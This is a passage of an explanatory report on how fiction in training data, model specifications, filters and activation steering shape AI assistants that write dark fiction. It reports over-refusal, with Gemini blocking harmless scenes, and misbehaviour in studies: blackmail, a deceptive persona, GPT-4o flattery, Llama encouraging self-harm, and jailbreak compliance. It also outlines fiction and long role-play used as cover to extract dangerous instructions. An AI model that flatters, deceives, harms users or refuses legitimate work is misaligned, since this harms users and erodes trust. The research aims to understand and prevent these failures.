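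The effect of the name is harder to explain in this way. A model that was simply reasoning about its goal should misbehave about equally often when only the name changes, because the goal and the threat are the same. The name seems to affect which character the model plays. That character could come from science fiction, from thrillers in which cornered humans use whatever they know, or from research on AI safety. Transformer cites Anthropic's report that an earlier Claude model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from transcripts in the company's own published research.

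The blackmail test may also encourage melodrama. A reader of *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a short research proposal, pointed to an existing criticism that the test's scenario is too much like a story. *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories*, a longer version of the proposal, describes a way to test this. Researchers would tell a model about an AI that is about to be replaced, in either dramatic or mundane language, then ask it either to write a science fiction story or to predict what would really happen. If dramatic language produced more misconduct even in the predictions, a pattern from fiction would seem to be affecting the model's judgement about real events.

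The proposal includes no results, and even a positive result would not identify which training texts were responsible. To identify them, researchers would have to pretrain the model again with only the fictional AI villains removed and the news and research left in. Nobody appears to have done this. The experiments by Tice and colleagues make it likely that writing about AI affects how an AI assistant behaves. Science fiction is a plausible contributor, but Anthropic's public statement is stronger than its evidence supports.

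### Removing bad stories or adding good ones

In the four-model comparison, adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misaligned choices after post-training to 9.3%, compared with 27.7% for removing text about AI. Doing both lowered it to 7.3%, so removal added little. However, the researchers wrote the added documents to match most of the test questions, an advantage the filter didn't have. The documents also helped with the held-back questions, but those posed similar dilemmas.

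The models trained on the added documents lost an average of two to four points out of 100 across seven tests of knowledge and skill, while the filtered model lost about one. But these averages don't measure how filtering affects a model's usefulness to writers, since a model trained on nothing about HAL would probably write a dull AI villain.

Cheerful fiction alone worked far less well than the documents about dilemmas. Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels with a kindly AI written into them, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. They also tried stories about a virtuous character identified only by an invented token. The likely reasons for the poor results are that most of the text was plot and scenery, and that the AI seldom faced a decision as serious as those in the tests. The models may also have been too small to generalise from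 the stories to the tests.

Anthropic's stories differ in that they describe the AI's inner state and its reasons as it decides what to do, and many show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These psychological details may explain the stories' success, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether any stories about kind AIs would do. Still, their results with the temptation examples suggest that a story should explain why the AI acts well.

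A developer of a writing assistant could apply this directly to dark material. The stories might show an AI that writes a frightening murder scene for a novelist and enjoys getting it right, then notices when the novelist shifts from discussing the book to discussing a real brother. No one has tested such stories, but they are closer to the situation the developer cares about than stories about a helpful robot on the Mississippi. The developer could also add them without removing any stories about AI villains.

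### Horror without machines

These experiments offer little reason to remove stories about human murderers. The filter targeted text about AI, so any stories about human killers in the web corpus largely remained in all four models' training data. The best model still chose the misaligned action less than 10% of the time, so it evidently did not need a corpus free of human cruelty to choose well in those tests. However, the tests covered an AI's decisions, not cruelty towards users.

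Horror stories about humans may still have some effect. The man in the desert influenced the reply about shutdown because his situation resembled the Assistant's, and many horror stories are about people who will do anything to survive. *Story Imprinting* also found that a character's feelings can transfer even when his words and actions are blameless. In some of its stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hinted that he disliked the task. A model trained on these stories chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories and 66% after training on stories whose narration suggested that the character enjoyed spreadsheets.

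Horror depends on this kind of narration. The human caretaker could carry the guests' bags and answer their questions correctly while the prose shows how much he looks forward to the night. If his pleasure transferred as the dislike of spreadsheets did, checking his dialogue would not reveal the problem. This is a guess based on fine-tuning with thousands of stories that all made the same point, but a novel in a pretraining corpus has far less influence. When the researchers mixed stories into more varied, pretraining-like text, traits transferred much more weakly.

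A developer who screens fine-tuning stories for characters like Lecter should still read both the narration and the dialogue. Software that murders the guests it serves deserves the most attention because the Assistant is also software that serves people. An attentive human caretaker probably comes next, ahead of a killer robot that never speaks.

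## How writing products handle dark material

Whether a finished assistant writes the caretaker's monologue for a novelist depends on more than its training. The company that made the model has written rules about violence, the writing product may add its own instructions, and separate software may scan the request and the reply. When the novelist doesn't get the scene, they often can't tell whether the model declined to write it or a filter deleted it. A filter doesn't change the model's character, but a rule that the company trains into the model may also change how it behaves in other conversations.

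### OpenAI's rules on violence

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI also trains its models to follow it. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as guidance for the researchers and trainers who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback. That draft included a rule against responding with "NSFW" (not safe for work) content, which could have excluded a good deal of transgressive fiction.

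The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec was more permissive. The commentator Mowshowitz describes three categories of risky content in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They differ in whether the model may write the content itself and whether it may transform text the user supplies, for example by editing or translating it.

| Category | Includes | Writing new text | Transforming the user's text |
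|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Hazardous information, sensitive personal data | No | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | In appropriate contexts | Yes |

The caretaker's murders belong in the last row, so the model should write them for a novelist. A true-crime writer's requests are more likely to fall in the middle row. The model could copy-edit a chapter that contains a witness's medical history, but it shouldn't supply that history.

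OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 edition, nobody can override the root rules (OpenAI, 2025). System instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by instructions from the developer who built the product, then those from the user. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing. A request for a foul-mouthed murderer presumably lifts it too. System-level rules can vary with a user's age, so a teenager and an adult may get different versions of the same scene.

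OpenAI's red lines take precedence over all this, and forbid using its models to "facilitate" grave harms such as genocide, torture and terrorism. That wording allows a history like Browning's, which describes mass murder without helping anyone to commit it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. It says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish such talk from threats or real planning, and to draw a line when a conversation moves towards them.

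In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on context, including what a model should infer from earlier conversations and stored memories. For example, stored memories of months of work on a crime novel are good evidence that a user who asks for another murder scene wants it for the book.

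The rules that matter most to novelists still seem to be in place after OpenAI's update to its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and context can still override guidelines. The stated purpose of the root rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. That could make the model more careful with true crime than with fictional crime.

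Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic puts more weight on character and virtue. The two approaches should agree on most requests for fiction, but they could differ on a request that no rule anticipated. For example, a bereaved mother might ask an assistant to play the drunk driver who killed her son, so that she can tell him what he did. The scene contains no gore or hazardous information, so nothing in the table rules it out. A kind person might still hesitate, or agree and watch closely for distress.

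Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has widened, and regrets that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI's new value of care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, would also give a model a reason to hesitate before playing the driver.

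Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI admitted in the 2025 edition of the Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit in which one model wrote test prompts for each statement in a company's published specification and the company's own model answered them. The audit found significant gaps between promises and behaviour. *SpecEval* also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to OpenAI's rules, which OpenAI blamed on badly weighted feedback. Even though the Spec permits gore, a novelist can't assume that a model will write it well, or at all.

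### When a story becomes a cover for instructions

Some people ask for fiction to get the real information a character would know. A user might request a thriller in which a chemist teaches an apprentice to make a nerve agent, with every quantity included. A company can try to train its model to guess why the user is asking, or to consider what someone could do with the reply.

An example in OpenAI's 2024 draft shows how easily guessing a user's intent can fail. The model refuses to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but it tells a shop owner which methods to look out for. OpenAI conceded that a thief could use the second answer, and described this as human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour. That position is reasonable for shoplifting but would be reckless for nerve agents.

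With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved from training based on refusals to safe-completion training, which aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, so the model needn't choose between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI reports that the new training made the model both safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

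Fiction can usually leave out working instructions because a scene rarely needs them. A poisoner can watch his wife stir her tea and think about how long he has waited, and readers don't need to know the dose. A developer could check a doubtful scene by deleting the character's name and the quotation marks. If the remaining text would help a real poisoner, the story was only a pretext for the instructions.

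The check doesn't work for propaganda, which is dangerous because it persuades. An extremist recruiter's speech might win over some readers even in quotation marks, and a good novel about extremism may need the speech to be persuasive. The February 2025 Spec said models should not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence, but how persuasive a fictional recruiter may be remains a matter of judgement.

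In role-play, a user may wait until the model has played a chemist for an hour before asking for a dangerous formula. Under the October 2025 rules, the model's earlier messages carry no authority, so a promise the chemist made in an early scene doesn't oblige the model to reveal the formula later. Quoted text has no authority either, so if a novelist pastes in a chapter where a cult leader orders everyone to abandon their principles, the model should treat the order as prose to edit.

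When a conversation becomes too long to process, ChatGPT drops some of the history, and users may not notice. It could lose the novelist's explanation of the plot but keep the murder. A writing product can guard against this by stating its purpose in instructions sent with every request.

A root-level rule in the October 2026 edition requires models that can act on the world to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. For example, an assistant playing the role of software that murders a cottage's guests should be careful with any real locks it can operate. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since an action's direct effects can be just as real.

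OpenAI can also disable a user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of OpenAI's statement. If OpenAI mistook a crime writer for a criminal, the writer could lose their accounts as well as help with a scene.

### Fiction services and filters

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, so it has to handle villains who respond to users. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes Character.AI as saying that it filters illegal or harmful content through "both automated moderation and human review". Character.AI also says it designs its models with "filters and limits" against inappropriate output. The moderation and review happen while people use the product. In this statement, Character.AI doesn't specify whether the limits come from training, standing instructions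 or both, or what fiction, if any, shaped the characters' voices. Human review also means that staff might read a horror role-play that its author thought was private.

In July 2026, ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Gore Content* recorded a ban on gore in the written policy of Runway, a video generation company. In November, Runway published an update clarifying that sword fights, shootouts and horror sequences were acceptable. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) explains that Runway wanted its written rules to match what its moderation allowed in practice. The change may therefore have affected filmmakers' confidence that they could finish a video more than it affected the videos themselves.

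Graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and sexualised depictions of minors remain forbidden. Runway also lets users report when a filter blocks an acceptable scene or passes one it should have stopped. A company that hears only about the scenes it should have blocked will tend to make its filter stricter.

Runway explains in *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) that, for ordinary video, its software scans the user's prompt and any images before the model generates the video, then scans the result before the user sees it. That last scan is impossible for live video, because the viewer watches each frame as the model produces it, so Runway designed a faster system that scans frames during the stream and halts it if something is wrong. Runway also checks the whole video before anyone can download it, because a frame that looks harmless alone may be objectionable in context.

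Chat assistants that display their replies word by word have the same problem. A filter may flag a scene only after the reader has seen half of it, and then the text disappears. Context also matters in prose, since each sentence in the caretaker's monologue could pass as hospitality and the menace appears only when a reader puts them together.

### Why assistants write shallow villains

A model may agree to write a villain and still write one badly. Yi and colleagues used a benchmark called Moral RolePlay and reported that models replace subtle malevolence with plain aggression. The benchmark contains 800 characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*; well-meaning people with flaws; egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king in *Game of Thrones*.

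The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a character profile and a scene, and had it continue in character. An LLM judge then looked for words, actions or thoughts that didn't fit the character, and rated each inconsistency from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*_m + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*_m is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer performances, which offer more chances to slip. A character who speaks four times, with one inconsistency rated 3 and another rated 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

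| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Paragons scored 0.59 higher than villains on average. For performances of equal length, that is roughly the deduction for one extra point of severity per character, so the average villain was noticeably worse but not ruined. Most of the drop came between flawed heroes and egoists. The models apparently start to struggle when characters are selfish, even if they are far from murderous, so a novelist may get as poor a result from a scheming sister in an inheritance drama as from a killer.

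Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the low scores. A shortage of examples can't explain much of the result if their full collection of characters resembles the fiction that models learn from. Villains made up only 2.6% of the collection, but egoists (27.5%) were more common than paragons (23.6%), and models still played egoists much worse.

The results for individual models fit the safety explanation less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.48 from flawed heroes to egoists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 0.30. Grok 4's fell by 0.56, although its maker, xAI, has promoted it as less restricted than its rivals. Training a model to be agreeable might make it play egoists poorly even if its developers were relaxed about violence. GLM-4.6, an open model from China, had the best villain score, 2.96. A model's rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard was a poor guide to how well it played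 villains. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may play these roles better.

The judge may also have contributed. A manipulative character often hides his cruelty behind good manners, and a judge looking for the listed trait "cruel" could mark a polite performance as out of character. Having novelists score a sample would show whether the judge penalised subtlety.

Yi and colleagues also compared telling the model it *was* the character with telling it that it was *playing* the character. The villains' scores were almost identical, at 2.61 and 2.60, so presenting the role as a performance did not measurably worsen the portrayal. This is useful because naming a role may help keep its traits separate from the assistant's own. Letting models reason before they answered did not reliably improve their portrayals of villains.

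### Harmless scenes that filters block

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that Google's Gemini app began refusing ordinary fiction after an update in late August 2026. Users said the app blocked scenes that mentioned blood or injury and sometimes suggested calling a crisis helpline. One said it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

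These reports remain unconfirmed. People whose stories went through had little reason to post, and the lower rating could reflect other changes in the update. The article relies partly on 26 tests by one user. It dates them to 9 August in one place and in another to 9 September, the day after the article was published. Running a fixed set of harmless scenes through the app before and after an update would provide much better evidence.

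Some users complained that replies vanished midway, and developers reported the same in Google's AI Studio with its safety setting on "Block none". If they are right, a separate filter was probably removing text that the model had written, and retraining the model on more horror wouldn't help the novelists affected.

Even a fairly accurate filter can stop far more honest writers than dangerous people, because so few requests for dark fiction are covers for harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is a cover, and that a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly stopping 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 90 of the 100 covers and 1,998 innocent requests, so about 96% of the requests it stops are innocent.

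A novelist also makes many requests. If each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of making 200 requests without a wrongful block is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. Nearly everyone who drafted a whole crime novel with this product would be wrongly blocked at least once. A company might accept these errors for scenes involving nerve agents, but they would be hard to justify for scenes involving blood. The company could avoid many of them by using a strict filter for hazardous information and a lenient one for gore.

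### The Assistant axis

A developer with access to a model's activations can monitor the character the model is playing, as well as filter the text it produces. Anthropic described a method for this, developed through the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 kinds of character, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. They recorded the typical activations for each character, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those activations varied most.

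In all three models, the most important direction reflected how much a character resembled the Assistant. Consultants, analysts and evaluators were at one end, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the average activations for the Assistant and those for the other characters. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, a model with activations *h* has the position

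*p* = *h* · *v*

A higher *p* means the model is closer to the Assistant. Models that had only been pretrained had a very similar axis, with therapists, consultants and coaches near the Assistant's end. This fits the persona account.

Pushing models along the axis away from the Assistant made them take on assigned identities more readily, and some invented human backstories and years of professional experience. When pushed far enough, they sometimes wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt. Pushing models towards the Assistant made them resist role-play and give significantly fewer harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

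The researchers then simulated thousands of long conversations to see whether models drifted without anyone pushing them. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant's end, but they drifted away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Revising a horror novel may therefore cause little drift, though that is different from answering as the killer for hours. Requests for a particular authorial voice, however, were among the messages that best predicted drift. In one example, a user found a draft "too clean" and wanted it to feel personal, which novelists often ask for.

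The researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant was dangerous by giving models a persona in the opening message and then making harmful requests. Models that stayed near the Assistant rarely complied. Some distant personas complied at substantial rates, but others did not. A hermit, for example, is far from the Assistant but not malicious, so a developer who measures only distance will flag many harmless characters.

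Activation capping limits the drift. The developer measures the range of positions that the model occupies during typical Assistant behaviour and intervenes only when it leaves that range. If τ is the limit on the side away from the Assistant, the correction can be written as

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, τ − *p*) *v*

Suppose τ is 8. A model at 9 is left unchanged, while a model at 5 is moved up by 3 to the limit. Capping cut harmful replies by roughly half and preserved performance on capability benchmarks. In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion and then encouraged thoughts of self-harm, but it did not do so when the researchers replayed the same messages with capping.

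Capping might make fictional characters less convincing. Writing a believable caretaker may take the model well past the limit, and pulling it back towards a consultant could make the character as shallow as the villains in Moral RolePlay. Good benchmark results wouldn't rule this out. A writing product might lift the cap while the model writes a scene and restore it when the user returns to ordinary questions. The model would then write the scene without that protection, so the product would still need to check the output.

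### A killer's monologue from request to output check

Suppose a company builds a crime-writing product on a model like these. In the system prompt, the company tells the assistant to help adult novelists, play villains as performances, and leave out working methods of killing. If OpenAI supplied the model, these would be developer instructions, which take priority over the user's but not over OpenAI's own. A novelist asks for a monologue by the caretaker on the night he chooses his first victim. The caretaker must be courteous and never mention death.

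A scanner reads the request before the model does. A list of forbidden words might stop it at "victim". A classifier that also receives the system prompt can see that the victim is fictional, and should let it through. The model then has to weigh the instructions. No root rule forbids the scene, the developer has invited such scenes, and the user has asked for one. It writes:

> The lady in room four wanted another blanket. I took her the thick one and asked who was expecting her on Sunday. Nobody, she said. I told her the road would be clear by then.

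A weaker model might have had the speaker promise to paint the walls with blood, which would have broken the brief and been less frightening. Before the novelist sees the monologue, a second scanner checks it for usable instructions, private details about real people and sexual content involving minors, and finds none. The scanner should also check whatever the assistant wrote outside the monologue for coldness towards the novelist.

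Next the novelist asks for the murder scene, in which the caretaker tampers with the boiler. The model can describe him kneeling with a torch between his teeth and the guests complaining of headaches at breakfast, but it leaves out what he did to the boiler. If the novelist asks for the exact alteration, the model can explain that the story doesn't need it and offer to expand the breakfast scene.

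Then the novelist writes that their brother has the same boiler and is staying alone at the family cottage this weekend. A scanner that checks one message at a time would not flag this, so it needs the earlier conversation, just as Runway's final check needs the whole video. The novelist may be planning to harm him, but their research has more likely frightened them. The model should drop the caretaker's voice and tell them to ring the brother now, have him turn the boiler off until an engineer has checked it, and make sure he has a working carbon monoxide alarm. If the novelist is worried about him, this advice could save his life, and it would not help someone who wanted to kill him.
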